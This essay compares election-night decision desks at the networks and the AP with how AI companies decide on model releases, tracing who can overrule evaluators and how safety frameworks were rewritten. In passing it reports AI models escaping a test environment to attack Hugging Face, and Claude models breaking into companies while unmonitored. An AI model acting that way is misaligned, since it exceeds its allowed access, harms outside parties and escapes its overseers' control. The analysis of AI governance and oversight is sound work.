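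None of the networks subscribed to the AP's special election-night wire, which sent new totals up to 12 times an hour. Joe Lenski, Mitofsky's partner on the CBS and CNN desk, said that at 3 a.m. they looked up the AP's numbers on Yahoo.

The AP's later figures show that it was reasonable to wait. Between 2:16 and 4:52, the AP added 192,095 votes for the two candidates to its count. Gore took 57.5% of them and needed 57.9% to draw level. Bush stayed ahead and eventually won, as the networks had projected, but nobody could have known that he would when they made the call.

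Boccardi and Wolman both outranked Johnson, and either could have ordered her to call the race. They asked for her reasons instead. It also helped that she could reach someone who knew the state, and that her customers were newspapers that would have had to print the error under their own names. But the AP had no formal rule to stop its chief executive from phoning at 2:30 in the morning, and a more impatient chief executive might have got a different answer.

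### The candidate's cousin

In July 1999 John Ellis, a cousin of George W. Bush, announced in the Boston Globe that he would stop writing about the presidential campaign, because he was loyal to Bush and readers had no way to know whether he was telling them the truth. Fox still put him in charge of its decision desk for the 2000 election.

Roger Ailes, then head of Fox News, defended Ellis before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He said that Ellis had almost 23 years' experience of calling elections, that Fox did not discriminate against people because of their families, and that three of the four people who had to agree to a call were Democrats. Nothing Ellis could have decided alone, he said, would have affected the outcome of the election. Ailes also said he had told his journalists that evening that "nobody will get fired here for being late".

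The unanimity rule counts against the charge that Ellis gave his cousin the state, as does the fact that desks with no Bush relatives made the same call within minutes. There is no good evidence that he misread the numbers on purpose. But this doesn't justify appointing him, because the person who runs a desk decides which states to look at first and when to put the question to colleagues, and a unanimous vote doesn't show how those choices were made.

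Dingell asked two members of CNN's outside panel about the column. Konner replied that if Ellis had written it, he had a real conflict of interest and should have had no part in decisions about his relatives. James Risser called it a perceived conflict. NBC had handled Ellis more carefully in 1988, when his uncle was running for president. It kept him off the decision desk but let him write the daily political news summary, which Risser thought was also a mistake.

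Fox could have avoided the argument by giving Ellis another job for the night. Instead, it investigated whether he had broken a rule and found that he hadn't. An AI company would make a similar error if it let someone with a large personal stake in a launch lead the evaluation, then defended the result by pointing out that the other evaluators had agreed.

### Arizona in 2020

Fox called Arizona for Joe Biden at 11:20 p.m. Eastern time on 3 November 2020. According to Axios' figures, he led by 8.5 points at the time, with an estimated 73% of the vote counted. He won the state by 10,457 votes, or about 0.3 points.

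Those figures do not quite fit together. If Biden led by 8.5 points with 73% counted and then lost the remaining vote by 59 to 41, as he reportedly did, he would have won by about 1.3 points. His actual margin fits better if officials had counted only about 69% when Fox made the call. Trump would then have needed about 59.5% of the remaining vote instead of 61%, and would have fallen short of that by half a point instead of two. Rounding and minor candidates explain some of the difference, so 69% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the desk had less room for error than it appeared to have from the numbers on its screens. As in Florida, the weak point was the estimate of how many votes were left.

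Critics, including analysts at other outlets, have said that the call was correct but premature. Fox's supporters reply that Biden won, and that the AP called the state for him at 2:51 a.m. and never withdrew the call. The AP's agreement gives Fox's call some support, but less than a wholly separate operation's would, because both organisations used the AP's vote count and the same large survey of voters. The AP also waited three and a half hours longer than Fox to see more votes.

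The critics of Fox's Arizona call have the stronger argument. A call is premature if the evidence does not justify the desk's stated certainty, even if the call turns out to be correct. Trump did much better among the late votes than analysts expected, and if he had done slightly better still, Fox would have been wrong. ABC applied this standard to itself after 2000, when it described its Florida call for Gore as mistaken and its call for Bush as premature. Fox's Arizona call rested on better data than the Florida calls did, but it was premature too, like the call for Bush.

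After such a narrow escape, any responsible news organisation would hold a review, and executives who asked hard questions about the model would have been doing their job. But they should not have asked whether the call had upset people.

### The requests to take it back

Trump's aides began protesting within minutes. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, phoned Rupert Murdoch, whose family controls Fox. Murdoch testified in the Dominion lawsuit that he could hear Trump shouting in the background, and that he told Kushner, "the numbers are the numbers." Arnon Mishkin, who ran the decision desk, went on air to defend its call. Chris Stirewalt, the network's politics editor, later told the House committee investigating the Capitol attack that by the time the desk learned how angry people were, it had moved on to the next state.

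Pressure from inside Fox lasted longer. *The Divider*, Baker and Glasser's book, quotes an email that the anchor Bret Baier sent two days after the election, as Biden's lead was narrowing. He wrote that the call was hurting the network and that the sooner Fox pulled it, the better, even if doing so was embarrassing. Baier has said that the book left out context, that he was asking at what margin Fox would have to reconsider, and that he told his colleagues he supported the desk. Asking what result would make the desk withdraw a call is entirely proper, but arguing for withdrawal because the call is hurting the network is much less so, and the quoted email appears to do both.

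Fox never withdrew its call of Arizona for Biden. The firewall held on that decision, partly because Murdoch, the network's owner, declined to do a favour for a president. He deserves some credit for this, but a protection that depends on the owner refusing such requests is not very secure.

### Nevada

The desk had less success with its next important call. Because Fox had already called Arizona for Biden, its count had him at 264 electoral votes, and Nevada's six would give him the 270 he needed. On Friday 6 November the desk was ready to call Nevada, which would have made Fox the first of the big networks to declare Biden president.

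Jay Wallace, the president of Fox News, refused. He wrote in a text message that he was "not there yet since it's for all the marbles", Baker reported in the New York Times in March 2023. Wallace thought the decision was a heavier burden than an ordinary state call. Fox declared Biden the winner on Saturday at 11:40 a.m., about a quarter of an hour after CNN. Biden carried Nevada by more than two points.

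Wallace's reason has some merit, because a mistake about the presidency does more harm than a mistake about a single state. CBS had also decided after 2000 to demand more evidence in the closest races. But CBS announced its stricter standard years before the next presidential election. Wallace applied his to one state, after the desk had reached its finding, while the network was losing viewers over its last important call. He is not reported to have identified any problem with the Nevada data. An executive could use the same argument to block any finding with serious consequences.

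The published evidence for this episode is reporting and a text message, and no court has ruled on it. The evidence that Wallace overruled the desk is fairly strong, but his motive can only be inferred.

### The meeting and the departures

On 16 November Suzanne Scott, the chief executive of Fox News, and Wallace held a video meeting with Baier, his fellow anchor Martha MacCallum and others to discuss the Arizona call. The New York Times obtained a recording. Scott said Fox's ratings would have been higher in the following days if it had not called Arizona, because the mystery would have lasted. This was the meeting where Baier and MacCallum asked for viewers' reaction to count alongside the statistics. MacCallum said, "In a Trump environment, the game is just very, very different."

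Fox said the narrow margin and a projection system that no other network had were bound to lead to a post-mortem. That would explain a meeting about the model, but it doesn't explain these remarks well, because viewers' feelings don't affect how Arizona voted. Their feelings could affect how gently an anchor breaks the news, but the anchors were discussing whether and when to make calls.

Stirewalt and Bill Sammon, the Washington managing editor who oversaw the desk, left Fox in January 2021. Fox attributed Stirewalt's departure to a restructuring, which also removed other staff from its digital operation. Stirewalt wrote soon afterwards that defending the Arizona call had made him the target of "murderous rage" from viewers.

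Court filings by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, cast doubt on Fox's statement that Sammon had simply retired. They quote a message from late November 2020 in which Murdoch suggested it might be best "to let Bill go right away", which would be "a big message with Trump people". They also quote Sammon's December message to Stirewalt about the network's coverage of supposed election fraud: "It's remarkable how weak ratings makes good journalists do bad things."

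Murdoch's message is the most damaging evidence in the episode. As owner, he had protected the call on election night, but within three weeks he was discussing firing Sammon, who was responsible for the desk, to please the people who had objected to the call. The message does not prove that the call was the only reason Sammon left. The evidence about Stirewalt is weaker, since other people lost their jobs at the same time.

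### What the lawsuits allege and what they document

The two lawsuits that produced or publicised this material were about defamation, not the decision desk. Dominion sued Fox in 2021 over broadcasts claiming that Dominion's machines had helped to steal the election. It alleged that Fox knowingly aired false claims to win back viewers who had left after the Arizona call. Smartmatic, another voting-technology company, filed its own suit in New York in February 2021 for $2.7 billion, alleging a similar motive.

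The desk came into Dominion's case because Dominion wanted to show what people at Fox knew and feared. If the court treated Dominion as a public figure, the company had to prove that Fox knew the claims were false or recklessly ignored the truth. Dominion's lawyers chose the messages that most helped their case, and Fox complained that they had cherry-picked quotations and stripped them of context. But Fox disputed the meaning of the messages and sworn testimony more than their existence.

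In March 2023 the judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false and left a jury to decide what Fox knew. In April, before the jury heard the case, Fox settled for $787.5 million and acknowledged the court's rulings that certain claims about Dominion were false. No court has therefore decided why Fox broadcast those claims, why Wallace held back Nevada or why the two editors left. Smartmatic's complaint does not settle these questions either, because it is one side's account.

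The record supports a narrower but still serious conclusion. People at the top of Fox knew that the Arizona call had cost them viewers, discussed it in those terms, and considered removing an editor partly for the effect on Trump's supporters.

### Fox in 2024

Fox kept Mishkin, who ran the desk again in 2024. That year, Fox correctly called the presidency for Trump at about 1:47 a.m., almost four hours before the AP.

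Fox kept him even though no one was more responsible for the Arizona call, which suggests that it did not simply purge the people behind it. Fox may have valued his skill, or may have thought that dismissing the best-known analyst would look too much like an admission. Either way, his colleagues could see that a person might make an unpopular call and keep their job.

The 2024 election did little to test the firewall, however, because calling a Trump victory early pleased most of Fox's audience and no executive had a commercial reason to resist it. The desk's independence will matter the next time it is ready to be first to call a result that its viewers dislike.

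### Which routes stayed open

In 2000 the networks' firewalls worked best against executives and political bias, which had little to do with the errors. ABC's separate room and single producer kept the control room at a distance, but the analysts could still see rivals' calls on television. This left the threshold for a call open to competitive pressure, because the analysts could lower it themselves without a manager's involvement. Shortage of time then made the data problems worse, since nobody stopped to compare VNS with the AP. ABC's pairs also failed to prevent an override, because the people with the strongest objections had no vote. The networks added to the harm by presenting a projection from incomplete returns as "the next president of the United States".

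Fox's unanimity rule guarded against one reckless analyst, and Ailes's promise about lateness protected the staff from punishment for waiting. Neither was designed for 2020, when people wanted the desk to make calls later or not at all. The desk had ample data that year, and nobody is known to have taken any of it away. Fox also rejected Scott's suggestion that it wait for official certification, which would have raised the threshold for a call. But calls needed an executive's approval, which let Wallace override the desk on Nevada. He asked for more certainty because the presidency was at stake, which also raised the threshold for that state.

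Fox had no visible protection for the editors' jobs. This probably did the most lasting damage, because it undid part of what the network had achieved by standing by its Arizona call. An analyst at Fox in 2022 could have learned from the call that the network would not retract a finding under pressure, but also, from what happened in January 2021, that the people who produced a finding might not be there for the next one.

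The AP blocked more of the routes for pressure than any network did. It had its own count, a person with the authority to decide, and superiors who asked questions without giving orders. But it still depended on the good sense of a few tired people, and six hours earlier it had made the same mistake as everyone else.

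## Who decides on a release inside AI companies today

At most leading AI companies, senior executives decide whether to release a model, and the people who test it advise them. The companies describe this procedure in their safety frameworks, which they revise often. Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026, so any statement about who can overrule whom needs a date.

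### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure for release decisions in an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document meant to satisfy Californian and European law, still relies on that appendix for the details.

OpenAI's framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

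Before OpenAI releases a model, evaluators run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, though OpenAI does not say who writes it. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by an outside evaluator. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report describes the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.

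The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. That person can decide without the group, so the group cannot stall a decision. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI publishes an account of major releases but may shorten it to protect its intellectual property or for safety.

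The evaluators and the advisory group can therefore only advise. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Members serve for one year, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, so a member who recommends against a lucrative release needs the chief executive's goodwill to stay on. OpenAI gives no rule about removing a member during the year.

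One argument for this arrangement is that a chief executive is easier to hold responsible than a committee. Another is that the filibuster clause stops a group from blocking a release by never reporting. OpenAI also says that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is the right way to handle an unclear result. But the arrangement is weakest where pressure is likely to be strongest, because OpenAI's leadership can release a model that the advisory group wanted to hold. At Fox in 2000, by contrast, an executive could hold back a call that the analysts wanted but could not start one that they opposed.

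The board's power to reverse a decision is limited. When leadership rejects a recommendation, the appendix does not require it to tell the committee, or to wait for the committee before going ahead. The board could end up reversing a release after customers already had the model.

The advisory group's job also mixes the safety finding with the release decision. When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose and try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Those are reasonable things for an executive to weigh, but odd instructions for the people who are supposed to tell the executive how dangerous the model is.

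A dispute arose in August 2026 over who manages OpenAI's evaluators. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI had not previously named the executive responsible for this work.

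In both accounts, a different leader is in charge of each danger, but the accounts differ on whether these leaders still form a team. This could matter if a model fell just short of several thresholds at once, because each leader would see only one near miss. The advisory group should see all the near misses if the reports mention them. OpenAI's published rules do not protect Jain or the research leaders from being fired over an unwelcome finding.

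### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have its chief executive and one safety official decide on releases together. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, staff sent a capability report with the test results to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a senior employee in charge of making the policy work. Those two determined whether the model had reached a threshold and whether to release it. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors.

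The evaluators advised, as they do at OpenAI, but the officer's consent was necessary. How well this protected the evaluators' findings depended on who held the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He understood the models but had a large personal stake in them and in the research that produced them. The policy did not specify who could appoint or dismiss the officer.

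The rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, these reports also give the company's reasons for going ahead and distinguish overall risk from marginal risk, the amount that Anthropic's models add to the risk others have already created. If the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it.

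That rule is stricter than anything OpenAI has written for its board committee, because it requires consent beforehand. It also makes sense to have people without shares examine the argument that "our rivals are doing it anyway," because that is the argument a company under commercial pressure is most likely to find convincing. But the rule applies only when the company admits to relying on that argument. An executive who wanted to avoid the vote could try to justify the same release by arguing that the overall risk was low.

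The Trust gained further powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and entitles it to regular briefings. None of these powers lets it stop a release, although it can also influence the company by electing directors. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, followed on 8 July.

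Anthropic's written findings now also cover models it has not released. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the review a model goes through before staff start using it. The decision to allow internal use deserves as much protection as the decision to release publicly, since a model that can break into computer networks is already running inside the company by the time anyone discusses a launch date. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may well catch mistakes, but it should not count as an independent check because the assessment is about Claude models.

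### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, when test results reach an "alert threshold", the company draws up a response plan and sends it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval. Google DeepMind's examples of these bodies are its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels can go on general release only after the appropriate body accepts the written argument that it is safe.

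A council that must consent is stronger on paper than a group that only advises, but its consent offers very little protection if its members run the products that are due to use the model. Google DeepMind did not say in that document which council would decide in a given case, who sat on the councils, who appointed or could remove the members, or whether a more senior executive could overrule them. It also did not give the evaluators a vote or say who they reported to.

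The councils also consider a model only if someone decides that it needs testing, so whoever decides what counts as a new model can keep the evaluators from being involved without overruling anyone. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of a Gemini model and said that the evaluations of its predecessor still applied. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of a watchdog called the Midas Project, Gallagher questions whether the two were the same model. Google replied that it had run additional safety evaluations.

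In its 2025 framework, Meta gave release decisions to a "leadership team". After research and product teams had reviewed the remaining risk, the leadership team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The evaluators had an advisory role. Meta did not say who sat on the leadership team or whether anyone could reverse its decisions.

Elon Musk's company xAI said in its 2025 framework that it intended to name an owner for each main risk, but it did not say whether an owner could refuse a release. It did adopt an unusually clear threshold. Gallagher reports that xAI was not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. CNN's one-point rule worked because analysts had no say in when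 it applied. A company that can decide which models its threshold covers keeps much more discretion than it appears to.

### How the frameworks scored

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, came from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

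The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

That gap was widest in governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge, audit and oversight by the board. The best available practice scored 75%, while the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning a company unit that checks whether staff follow the rules and reports to the board instead of management. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Stelling and colleagues concluded that independent oversight was "largely absent". They also found that most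 companies left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

These figures measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies' practice may not match their documented commitments, that they scored the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. A company that never mentions its audit team would score zero even if the team were excellent, and a company could score well by describing an audit team that it ignores. Members of the same group had also proposed the framework behind the benchmark earlier that year, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would be at a disadvantage.

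The governance results are still the most useful part of the study. Testing a model for an unknown danger is an unsolved scientific problem, but internal audit is an established practice that banks have used for decades. Seven well-funded companies could presumably have written a paragraph about their internal auditors, if they had any. Some of the scores will be out of date by now. Anthropic's certainly is, because the company rewrote its policy two months after the study came out.

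### Rewriting the rule

A company under pressure to release a model can change the rule that the evidence would trigger, without altering the evidence or threatening anyone's job. The evaluators still report exactly what they found, but the finding no longer holds up the release.

Some revisions are plainly reasonable. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months so that evaluators would not have to rush. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. A company trying to hide a weakened rule would probably not have disclosed these problems.

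Anthropic made a more troubling change later, on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that protection against theft no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic knew which model was about to need the standard when it relaxed it. Few companies could stop a determined employee with the right access, and a standard that nobody can meet is not much use. But Anthropic could have dealt with suspicion about its motives by keeping the old wording and publishing an exception, with reasons, for that one release.

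OpenAI made a larger change in April 2025, when it added a clause that lets it reduce the safeguards it requires if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI could now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". The public announcement is a good condition, but the clause is weak because OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others, and because every other company may settle for safeguards just above those of the least careful company in the industry.

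Companies can also reinterpret a framework without changing its text. Gallagher describes how OpenAI, after rating a coding model "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, argued that its framework was ambiguous and required safeguards against a misbehaving model only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The framework partly supports this reading because it describes the danger as arising together with that ability, but the requirement in the next column has no such condition. A court would normally settle a dispute like this, but OpenAI interpreted its own rule while it had a model waiting to be released.

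Stelling and colleagues suggest publishing a log of changes with a justification for each, so that outsiders can tell a correction from a weakening of the rules. Anthropic keeps such a log, which is why so many of these examples come from Anthropic. A company that changed its rules without disclosing it would look better unless someone compared the versions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most important rewrite so far in February 2026. Since 2023 the company had promised that if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and the matching safeguards were not ready, it would hold the model back, and would stop training more capable ones if necessary. The promise applied whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 replaced it with the Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic said that the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its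 decisions more transparent and accountable.

Two people at the company gave more pointed reasons. Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company into a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

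His argument is good and applies to any firewall around evaluators. If one test result can halt a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, everyone who handles that result knows it. The danger is greatest when the evidence is unclear and evaluators have to make a close call, as they did by early 2026. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

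But Anthropic could have eased the pressure on its evaluators without dropping the promise. It could have had people with less to lose make the finding, or let the board suspend the promise in a particular case, by a recorded vote and for published reasons. Removing the promise does make an honest finding easier, but partly by making the finding matter less. Karnofsky's account also casts some doubt on Anthropic's earlier findings, since outsiders have only the company's word that it resisted the pressure he describes.

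Kaplan's reason is harder to answer. When the American networks agreed to wait for the last polls to close, the promise put them at little disadvantage because it bound all of them. Anthropic made its promise alone, and if it had stopped, a less careful company might have taken the lead. Gallagher strongly criticizes the rewrite but agrees that the old policy failed because it applied to only one company. She concludes that self-imposed rules will converge on the weakest, and that the government should ensure that someone other than the companies writes minimum standards. She cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

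Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic handled a California law that requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document for this purpose instead of submitting its detailed policy. Only the vague commitments in that document are legally binding, so the company could drop its promise to pause without breaking the law.

Some people inside the industry also doubt that such decisions should be left to executives. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* on 24 November that more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI had told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some thought the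 problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. These anonymous accounts are not about the February decision, but they are relevant to it because, without a binding promise, employees who think Anthropic should hold a model back have to rely on its executives' judgement.

Anthropic's defenders can point to its actions since the rewrite. In April it added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and on 30 November it did so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

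The pause shows that Anthropic could still stop after dropping the promise. But it does not replace the promise, because the people who chose to begin the pause can also choose to end it, and an evaluator who thinks they are ending it too soon has no rule to cite. The AP was in much the same position in 2000, when everything turned out well because the people in charge happened to behave sensibly.

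### OpenAI's new requirements

OpenAI, by contrast, appeared to be moving towards stricter rules in late 2026. A spokesperson told Mills for the Axios article of 24 November that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Axios gave no details of the requirements. They probably include some of the measures OpenAI had announced since August, but the company has not confirmed this.

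The first of these announcements followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, monitoring its models more closely throughout development and introducing safeguards earlier. OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also attributed them to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

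OpenAI went further on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to put it into practice. Then, six days before the Axios article, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides safeguards into three stages: containing a model during research, testing its alignment and watching its behaviour when staff start to use it, and protecting against misuse once the public has it.

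If these are the new requirements, they could help evaluators a lot. A company that must write a safety argument before it continues training will find problems months before the launch date, when a delay is less disruptive and fewer people have promised the model to customers. But the announcements mainly cover what must be in place before a model moves to the next stage. They do not set out a new procedure for deciding whether those requirements have been met. The only detailed procedure OpenAI has published is still the April 2025 appendix, which allows the chief executive to set aside the advisory group's recommendation.

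In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The same document set out the safeguards and still cited the existing framework. OpenAI deserves credit for a finding that was bound to cause it trouble, but it wrote the standard for the next step when it already knew which model would have to meet it.

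## What pressure on AI evaluators has looked like

Most of the documented pressure on AI evaluators has been about time. Current and former staff, usually unnamed, have described short tests and hurried launches, and one company has admitted using a model before a safety board reviewed it. None of the best-documented cases closely resembles Fox's Nevada call, where an executive refused to use the analysts' finding.

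### Less time to test

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into a single week (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). Some safety staff felt pressed to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One person said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

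OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said that the tests had been sufficient but that this was not the best way to do them. Both sides agreed that the testing took a week and disagreed about whether that was enough, so this is good evidence that the testing was rushed, but not that the finding was wrong.

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) covered more than one launch. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, and someone involved said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which was about to launch.

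OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible and would explain some of the time saved. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote in its report on o3 that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time, and the developer's automation doesn't help an outside tester if the model arrives late. There is strong evidence that testing time shrank but weaker evidence about why, although Criddle's sources blamed competition.

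Some of this has improved. OpenAI published the full safety report on GPT-4o about three months after launch, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the release and includes results from at least four outside evaluators. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and that it had not completed its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when it works as an agent. Those tests matter because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the institute's complaint.

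Better models can also take longer to test. In one assessment, OpenAI's experts left Astra to attack a web browser without their help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break a fully protected version. A team with two days could have run the first test but would have had little time left to discover the mistake.

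### The board that Microsoft bypassed

The clearest breach of a rule happened in 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

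Microsoft initially denied this, saying the tests had not used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company looked again and confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and approved them only later.

A confirmation from the accused company is about the best evidence an outsider can get. Microsoft described the test as small, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. The false denial may well have been an honest mistake by a press office that didn't know what the Bing team had done. If so, the board probably didn't know either, and so had no chance to refuse the test.

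OpenAI has since added an earlier check. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before staff could use it internally, and then went through a period of restricted use. This process would cover an early version inside OpenAI, but would cover one at a partner company only if the partner had to follow the same rule.

### New tests and new wording

Changes to thresholds and to what companies tell the public are harder to judge, because companies often have good reasons for them. OpenAI used Astra's safety report to retire two of its three tests for the Critical threshold in biology and introduce three new ones. It admitted that the pass marks for the new tests were hard to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

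A company that replaces its tests while a model is waiting for release should expect suspicion. OpenAI also published Astra's scores on the old tests, so anyone can check whether the change mattered. The old tests would have led to the same finding, since Astra scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and about 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%.

OpenAI also revised the report's wording on 9 September, six days after the release. It expanded the discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also removed a chart comparing models on one measure, saying that it wanted to reduce confusion. There is no sign that anyone pressured the people who wrote the first version, but customers who read it in the first week got a more confident account than OpenAI later gave.

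*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said at a September briefing that published evaluations may not represent how companies use their models, since companies often run them internally with safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged doing this during tests. OpenAI's safeguards were off when its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models were running without the usual monitoring when they broke into three companies. An evaluator's finding about the public version of a model can therefore be honest even when a less restricted version is causing trouble.

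### The people who left

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Coxon's resignation is therefore better evidence of alarm about where the companies are heading than of interference with any particular test.

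David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on evaluators, because he led the writing of the company's safety reports. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from Digital Market Reports, says that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was in a better position than almost anyone to notice whether findings were softened before publication. But his complaint about culture doesn't identify a specific change to a report, and without one outsiders can't judge between his account and the company's.

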